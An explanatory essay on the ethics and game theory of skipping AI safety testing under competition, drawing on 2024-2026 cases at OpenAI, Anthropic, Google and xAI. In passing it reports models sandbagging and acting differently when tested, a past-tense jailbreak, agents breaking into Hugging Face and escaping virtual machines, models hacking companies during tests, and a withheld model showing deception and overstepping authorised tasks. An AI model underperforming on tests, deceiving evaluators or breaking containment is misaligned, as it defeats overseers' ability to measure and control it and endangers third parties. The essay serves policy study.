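# Competitive pressure and the ethics of skipping AI safety testing

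## What counts as skipping safety testing, and how is competition used to defend it?

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test that an AI model's developer, or an outsider working with the developer, runs before release to find dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies or weak safeguards. Such tests take days or weeks, and the developer cannot sell the model while they run. The companies that build the most capable models compete closely for customers and investment, so every week of testing puts a developer at a disadvantage. A developer can release sooner by skipping or shortening tests, and some people defend this by saying that rivals do the same, or might. Whether that defence works depends partly on strategy, which game theory studies, and partly on ethics.

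The law leaves developers much of the choice about safety testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal duties. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but the government had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the act's safety duties, though CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary.

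### What the tests are and how long they take

Tests of ability measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Tests of tendency measure what it is inclined to do, such as deceive its users. A developer needs both because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, proof that a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt it. Tests of safeguards check whether the model's refusals and filters withstand attacks.

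The two main testing methods are benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, which makes models easy to compare. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and adapt their approach to the model. The developer's own staff can do either, and so can outsiders such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Outside testing can depend on government policy as well as the developer's goodwill. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph story, reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and reversed that request only in October 2026.

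Thorough testing is slow because asking a model to do something does not reliably show whether it can. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still have the information, and an attacker who gets past the refusal will obtain it. Under the European code, developers should therefore give evaluators a version with the fewest safeguards, match the skill of likely misusers in testing, and supply the tools the model will have in real use. Evaluators also need time to design the tests, fix bugs, run them and interpret the results. The code's suggested minimum is 20 business days for most risks and methods.

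*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists publicly documented periods of access for outside testers. For models released in 2025 and 2026, these ranged from three working days to about four weeks. An AI model compiled the list and a person only spot-checked it, and many developers disclose no duration, so the list gives a rough range but not a reliable average.

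### What a passed test shows

Passing a safety test means that particular testers, with particular tools and limited time, did not find a particular danger. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why the danger may still be there. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer by shortcuts, so the score misstates its ability. Some models perform below their real level when tested, which is known as sandbagging, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Benchmarks can also miss bad behaviour. In one experiment, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. Users also find weaknesses that no tester thought of. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round safety training.

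The test format also affects the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. Testers who give a bare model multiple-choice questions may therefore misjudge how safe it is as an agent, with software that lets it plan and use tools.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers present testing methods fundamentally inadequate for truly powerful models. He argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. He also argues that testing a model that may be able to deceive its testers is circular, because the results are reliable only if the model is not deceiving them.

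Safety tests can reliably reveal dangerous abilities even when a pass is only weak evidence that a model is safe, so their limits do not mean that a developer loses little by skipping them. A model that walks a tester through an attack has shown that it can do so, whatever other abilities it may be hiding. Test results also change what developers do. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Häggström's objections, if they are right, support better tests or a longer wait before release.

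### Which omissions count as skipping

Skipping safety testing means not running an evaluation that the developer has good reason to run, or cutting it too short to serve its purpose. The definition requires a good reason because some omissions are harmless. The European code lets a developer forgo outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on relevant light benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. A lab that checks these points and then releases a slightly weaker version of an existing model without outside evaluation is not skipping safety testing.

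A developer has clearly skipped safety testing if it had good reason to run a test and never ran it. Shortened tests are harder to judge because the time a test needs depends on what it looks for. An automated benchmark may take an afternoon, while testing for a new kind of hazard may take months, so the code's 20 days is only a guide. One sign of a problem is that the evaluators cannot reach a view. miclchen's list includes a 2026 case in which the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of a model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Whether the developer skipped anything in such a case depends on whether other tests covered the same danger.

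Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and testers often receive an early one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period. Such a rule must specify whether the period starts at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is sufficiently similar to the model people will use. Similarity is also the right test for whether a developer has skipped safety testing. If later training could have changed what an evaluation measured, nobody has evaluated the released model in that respect, and the developer has skipped that part of the testing.

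Running a safety test and ignoring the result is a different failing from skipping the test. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, describes how Ford, under intense competitive pressure, sold the Pinto even though the car routinely failed rear-end collision tests. A company that ignores failed tests has a weaker defense than one that skips them, because it knows of the danger rather than only suspecting it.

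A developer that runs safety tests but keeps the results private is failing to be open, not skipping testing. However, rivals who cannot see that the tests took place may assume they did not, and cut their own.

In the last form, employees use a new model for ordinary work, including research on its successor, before the tests are finished. Häggström observes that even the testers are exposed to a model whose ability to manipulate people nobody has yet measured. annawang would bar all internal use beyond safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, by contrast, applies its risk assessment to models released outside the company and only in some cases to internal use. Early staff use counts as skipping where the danger could arise inside the company, for example from a model that evades oversight, but not with regard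 to the public if the tests finish before release and the developer can still act on the results.

### The two-lab case

Two hypothetical companies, Lab A and Lab B, finish similar models at the same time. Each can test for eight weeks or release immediately. A release has a 1% chance of seriously harming outsiders if the model has been tested and a 4% chance if it hasn't. These figures are invented. Eight weeks is twice the minimum that the European code suggests, and Häggström notes that nobody has reliable probabilities of catastrophe for real releases.

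The fall from 4% to 1% happens because the lab repairs the faults that testing finds or holds the model back. A lab that tested but ignored the results would stay at 4%.

Suppose too that both labs release their models, and that the two risks of harm are independent. The chance that at least one model causes serious harm is then about 2% if both labs test (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), about 5% if only one tests (1 − 0.99 × 0.96), and about 7.8% if neither does (1 − 0.96 × 0.96).

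### The competitive-pressure argument

The managers of Lab A might defend immediate release like this:

1. Proper testing would delay the release.
2. Rivals skip comparable tests, or might.
3. A developer that tests while its rivals skip will suffer a serious loss.
4. Its restraint will not make outsiders safer, because a rival's untested model will reach them anyway. It may even make them less safe, if the rival that takes the lead is more careless.
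5. Morality does not require a developer to bear a serious loss for a precaution that its rivals do not take and that protects nobody.
6. Therefore the developer may skip the tests.

Evidence can confirm or refute the first four premises. The fifth is a moral principle, and without it the others would explain why a developer skips testing but not justify it. The second premise has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a rival *might* skip testing, which is true in any market with more than one firm. If that possibility is enough, the argument justifies skipping almost everywhere, and Lab A and Lab B can each cite the other.

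A developer that would have skipped testing anyway also cannot use competition as a defense. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish race dynamics, which create pressure to release before adequate testing, from corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit. An indifferent lab may cite its rivals, but they are not the reason it skips testing.

Four claims run together in the argument, and any of them can be true while another is false.

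The claim "we would suffer a serious loss" is about the developer's own interests. Bengio and colleagues support part of it. They say a firm that delays a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They also point out that many of the potential harms fall on third parties, so the firm pays for the test while other people get much of the protection. For Lab A, an eight-week delay might mean a poor quarter or bankruptcy, and people use "serious" for both.

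"Everyone does it" is a complaint about fairness. Lab A objects to running safety tests that Lab B skips, and it could object even if the delay would do it little harm. The claim needs evidence of what rivals do, which is hard to get when they do not publish their tests.

"Our restraint changes nothing" is a claim about consequences, and Häggström lists this kind of thinking among the likely motives of AI companies. The claim is false in the two-lab case. Even if Lab B skips testing, testing by Lab A cuts the chance of serious harm from about 7.8% to about 5%, because Lab A's model poses a separate danger. The claim would be true if Lab B's model already created the same danger, for example by giving criminals the one recipe that Lab A's testing was meant to keep from them.

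A stronger defence is that skipping tests serves the public, because a more careless rival would otherwise win. Häggström finds a related belief inside the companies, that humanity needs them to build superintelligence before the others do. This defence works only if eight weeks could decide who leads and Lab A would still be the safer leader after skipping its own tests. The two-lab case gives no reason to accept the second condition, since an untested model carries a 4% risk whichever lab releases it, so anyone using this defence has to add a difference between the labs. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint changes nothing, because if the outcome is the same whatever Lab A does, Lab A cannot give anyone the lead.

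### Rational or permissible, justified or excused

An act is strategically rational if it serves the agent's goals given the agent's beliefs, and permissible if morality allows it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who proposes to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Whether the jump is rational for the driver depends on what he wants and how he weighs the risk, but whether it is permissible depends on what he owes his passengers, whom he at least asks first. Similarly, a proof that skipping safety testing is Lab A's best commercial response to Lab B would not settle whether Lab A may do it. An act can also be irrational but permissible. A lab that tested for a year out of excessive caution might ruin itself without wronging anybody.

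A defence can also be either a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that the act was permissible in the circumstances, as when someone breaks a neighbour's window to reach a child in a burning house. An excuse grants that the act was wrong but reduces the blame, as when someone breaks the window in a panic, wrongly believing that there is a fire. Häggström cautions, about the motives he lists, that "an explanation for a behavior is not automatically an excuse for it", still less a justification.

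If competition justifies skipping safety testing, Lab A did nothing wrong and may do the same with its next model. If competition only excuses it, Lab A should have tested, outsiders have a legitimate grievance, and the managers must look for a way to avoid repeating it, though they deserve less blame than they would have in an easy market. The claim about a careless rival can only be a justification, because anyone who makes it is arguing that skipping was the better course. The claim about serious loss could be a justification, if it means that no lab has to go bankrupt for the sake of a test, or an excuse, if it means only that few managers would have tested under the same pressure.

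## What have AI developers done with safety testing under competitive pressure?

The competitive-pressure argument relies on the claim that rivals skip comparable tests, or might. The public evidence consists mainly of news reports and companies' own policies and announcements. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Reporters described hurried tests in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 both companies accepted delays for safety reasons. The causes are harder to establish than the events. A company's statement that competition was the reason for its own decision is good evidence. Anonymous employees' accounts are weaker evidence, and a release date close to a rival's is weaker still.

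### Hurried tests and late reports in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in The Washington Post (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*) that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to keep the launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The timing suggests but does not establish that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google.

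*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, April 2025) reported that staff and outside testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. The article linked the change to pressure to keep a competitive edge. It also raised concerns that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier checkpoints rather than the released model. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the final models. If so, the shorter tests may still have been adequate, and OpenAI skipped nothing. The link to competition is better supported here than for GPT-4o, but it depends on anonymous accounts that OpenAI disputed.

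The complaints against Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were about missing documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, until April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model (Zeff, 2025, *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, TechCrunch). In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an openness pledge it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

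xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. A model card followed in August. Both companies have since published safety documents alongside new models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November 2025.

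If Google and xAI described their testing accurately, they ran their tests but were not open about them. Competition may explain why they released the models first and wrote the documents later, but neither company gave it as the reason. Their silence still left rivals to guess how well anyone had tested the models.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Under version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

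That version also let OpenAI respond if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". In that case, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

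The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements for safeguards, but it does not permit OpenAI to skip tests. OpenAI could hardly judge whether weaker safeguards would add to the overall risk without knowing what its own model can do. The clause also applies only after a rival has released a model, so suspecting that a rival might neglect safety is not enough to trigger it.

OpenAI judges whether it has met these conditions. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and reaches the conclusion in its title. A reader might agree because the framework lets OpenAI's leadership approve or reject the safeguards that a group of senior staff recommends, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

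In May 2026 OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed an unconditional promise. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

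Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises, for example, to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

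An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
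| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

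The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation that the competitive-pressure argument describes. For cases outside the table, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". In version 3.1, in April 2026, it had added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

The policy also sets rules for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little risk given the risks other companies' models pose anyway. This is close to the claim that restraint changes nothing. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk analysis to go ahead while the risk across the industry is high, it must report what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees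 the company, must both approve the decision.

Competition is better documented as a cause here than in any of the earlier cases because Anthropic named it. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

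Competition was probably not the only reason Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for it for about a year, and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also argues that the old policy bound Anthropic less tightly than people thought, though he accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

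In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, worry that other developers will use the policy change as an excuse.

Anthropic loosened its promise about when to hold back a model but kept its duties to test. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including evaluation results, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. However, the looser promise could make the tests less useful. In the two-lab case, testing lowers the risk only if the lab acts on the results. If a result was alarming enough, the old policy required Anthropic to hold the model until its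 safeguards were adequate, whereas the new policy lets the company release the model if it explains why the benefits justify the risk.

The two companies' policies also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system before it relaxes any requirements, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it has no commitment to delay when it lacks that evidence. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because of what rivals might do. It concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

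### Pauses and a withheld model in 2026

The companies' conduct later in 2026 fits poorly with the idea that competition prevents any company from stopping. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two separate concerns. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability.

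OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time suspending both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In October, OpenAI described its new containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and reported that its own models, acting as attackers, had found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

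Both pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do to prevent a danger nobody had yet seen. They also concerned training and containment more than pre-release testing.

Despite close competition, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal account that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

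Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but had concerns about how the company made it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said it was great news that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short, but that such choices should not rest solely on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

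Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the step as a pause in general releases, but Lotz and Fortune both report a delay to training.

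Anthropic chose a delay not much shorter than the eight weeks that Lab A wants to avoid, although this was not an example of pre-deployment evaluation, because the model did not yet exist. The Fortune report *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) records that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading cannot isolate the effect of the announcement, particularly for a company listed less than two weeks earlier, and it does not measure customers lost later. Still, the rise counts against assuming that every delay brings the serious loss that the competitive-pressure argument predicts.

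Anthropic's critics would dispute that it is a cautious company that chose to slow itself down. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. If they are right, Anthropic has helped create the competitive pressure it cites.

### What employees and outside researchers fear

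*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. It reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the matter said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us".

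The employees described what they feared executives would do, so their testimony does not show that anyone has skipped a test. It does not show that competition was the motive either, since a company without rivals can still put profit before safety. The account also includes evidence of restraint. Both companies had held back powerful models because they struggled to make them safe enough.

Researchers outside the companies have criticized testing more directly. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that too little red-teaming may have contributed to some recent incidents, which he did not name. He also suggested that the evaluations published before a release may not represent how the models are actually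 used. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged part of the problem. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models had lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

Safety tests often properly involve switching safeguards off, so the error in these incidents was failing to contain the model securely. Chan's remark about untested internal models describes something closer to skipping tests, but it does not show that competition caused the gap. Possible explanations include hurry and misplaced confidence in the test environment.

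*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which participants saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. Of 24 risks, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic safety measures in place, the estimate for competition fell to between 5% and 10%.

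Saeri and colleagues point out that these figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The survey's definition of competitive dynamics also includes the claim that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the answers are not independent evidence for that claim. They do show that the experts think the danger is grave and that precautions would reduce it. The experts answered before the pauses of 2026.

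### Do rivals skip tests?

These cases give only limited support to a manager at Lab A who says "our rivals skip their tests." The best example is OpenAI's shortened testing in 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI denies that its tests were inadequate. The example is also old for an industry that changes this quickly. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was withholding a model that had failed its tests. A manager who cites OpenAI's conduct in 2024 as a reason to skip tests now would have to explain why its later conduct does not count.

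The pauses do not prove that rivals test properly. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies, and a company that stops training after a break-in may still rush the tests for its next release. There is also little evidence about developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Lab A might reasonably worry about a competitor that publishes little and whose staff do not talk to reporters.

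The weaker claim, that rivals might skip safety testing, is much easier to defend, and companies have acted on it. Anthropic's revision shows how this belief can spread. When a company loosens its own promise because it expects rivals to be careless, those rivals can cite the looser promise as a sign that the company might skip tests. Lab B could reason this way about Lab A even if both were still running every test. Whether the mere possibility that Lab B will skip makes skipping the better commercial choice for Lab A depends on what each lab stands to gain and lose.

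## When does game theory say that skipping tests pays?

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. An analyst describes a game by listing the players, their options, and each player's payoff for every combination of options. A payoff is a number that represents how well an outcome serves that player's goals. The payoffs below for Lab A and Lab B are invented and represent commercial results.

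A lab's best reply is the option with the highest payoff for that lab, given what the other lab does. When each lab's choice is a best reply to the other's, the labs are in a Nash equilibrium, and neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Modest changes in the payoffs can switch Lab A's best reply from testing to skipping, or the reverse.

### Three versions of the two-lab case

The table gives Lab A's payoffs in three different games. Lab B's are the mirror image.

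| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs test | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lab A tests, Lab B skips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lab A skips, Lab B tests | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both labs skip | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that skips testing wins customers from a rival that tests. If Lab B tests, Lab A gets a payoff of 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Lab A does better by skipping in both cases, so skipping is its dominant strategy. The same is true for Lab B, so both labs skip and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

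The assurance game differs only in the lone skipper's payoff, which drops from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because most customers prefer a tested model. Lab A now does best by copying Lab B. If Lab B tests with probability p, testing gives Lab A an average of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and skipping gives it 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Testing is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. Both labs prefer mutual testing, but mutual skipping is also an equilibrium, and mistrust can lead them to it. For example, a lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to test or skip expects 2 from testing and 2.25 from skipping.

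Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The lone skipper gets 4 again, but both labs get 0 if both skip, perhaps because two untested releases would cause a scandal that ruins the market. Each lab does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so there are two equilibria in which one lab tests and the other skips, and each lab wants to be the skipper. In a third, mixed equilibrium, the labs choose at random. If its rival tests with probability p, a lab's expected payoff is 1 + 2p from testing and 4p from skipping. These are equal when p is 1/2, so each lab tests half the time, and neither tests in a quarter of cases.

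The competitive-pressure argument, "we skip because they skip," describes a best reply only in the assurance game. With these payoffs, skipping pays for Lab A there only if it thinks the chance that Lab B will skip is greater than one in three. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lab A would skip even if it were certain that Lab B was testing, so Lab B's conduct is not the reason skipping pays. In chicken, evidence that Lab B is skipping is a reason for Lab A to test.

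### Repeated releases

Labs release one model after another, so each can respond to what its rivals did last time. Suppose Labs A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each tests until the other skips, then skips forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat to skip forever is credible because skipping is a lab's best reply once it expects the other to skip.

A lab that skips testing gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2. The threat therefore sustains testing if the next round's payoffs count at least half as much as this round's.

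The value of δ depends on how much the labs care about later profits and how likely they think another round is. If both believe that the present release will probably settle the race for good, δ falls below 0.5 however patient they are. Slow detection also weakens the threat. If Lab B discovers the skipping one round late, Lab A gains for two rounds before it is punished, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

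Repetition makes mutual testing possible but not certain, since two labs that always skip tests are also in equilibrium. Under the grim trigger, a lab that runs its tests but does not publish them could set off permanent retaliation by mistake. The retaliation consists of releasing untested models, so outsiders bear part of the punishment.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each team chooses how much safety to give up, not just whether to test. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking.

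A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n when there are n teams. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

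Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

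In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them, and more information about each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks but rarely win. When they know everyone's, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

Adding teams or information sometimes lowers the risk instead of raising it. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra competitors reduce the risk by making a weak winner less likely. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Information about rivals can also reduce the risk when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

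The teams would all be better off if none of them skipped safety. With five teams, full enmity and no information, each can expect a payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all five chose full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by the winner to share exceptional profits. Sharing makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lowering e.

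The result about information depends on the assumption that the smallest lead wins outright. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how decisive a lead is. They find that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. In their model, public information is less dangerous than each side knowing only its own strength, unless a small lead is highly decisive. They also point out that an actor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

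In models of races between states, the risk also depends on the position of the state that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up if it is not very capable or its rivalry with the leader is only moderate. Early use is a danger when the laggard is capable and the rivalry is bitter. In a laboratory race, people who fell behind also tended to take more risks (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. This pact can hold without an enforcer, but when the prize for leading is large, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too wide.

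### When developers copy the most successful

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team calculates its best choice, while Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that developers imitate whoever is doing well. In their model, a race lasts W rounds and ends with a prize, B. Careful developers pay for safety and move at speed 1. Careless ones pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. Others start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who met in pairs and copied the more successful strategies.

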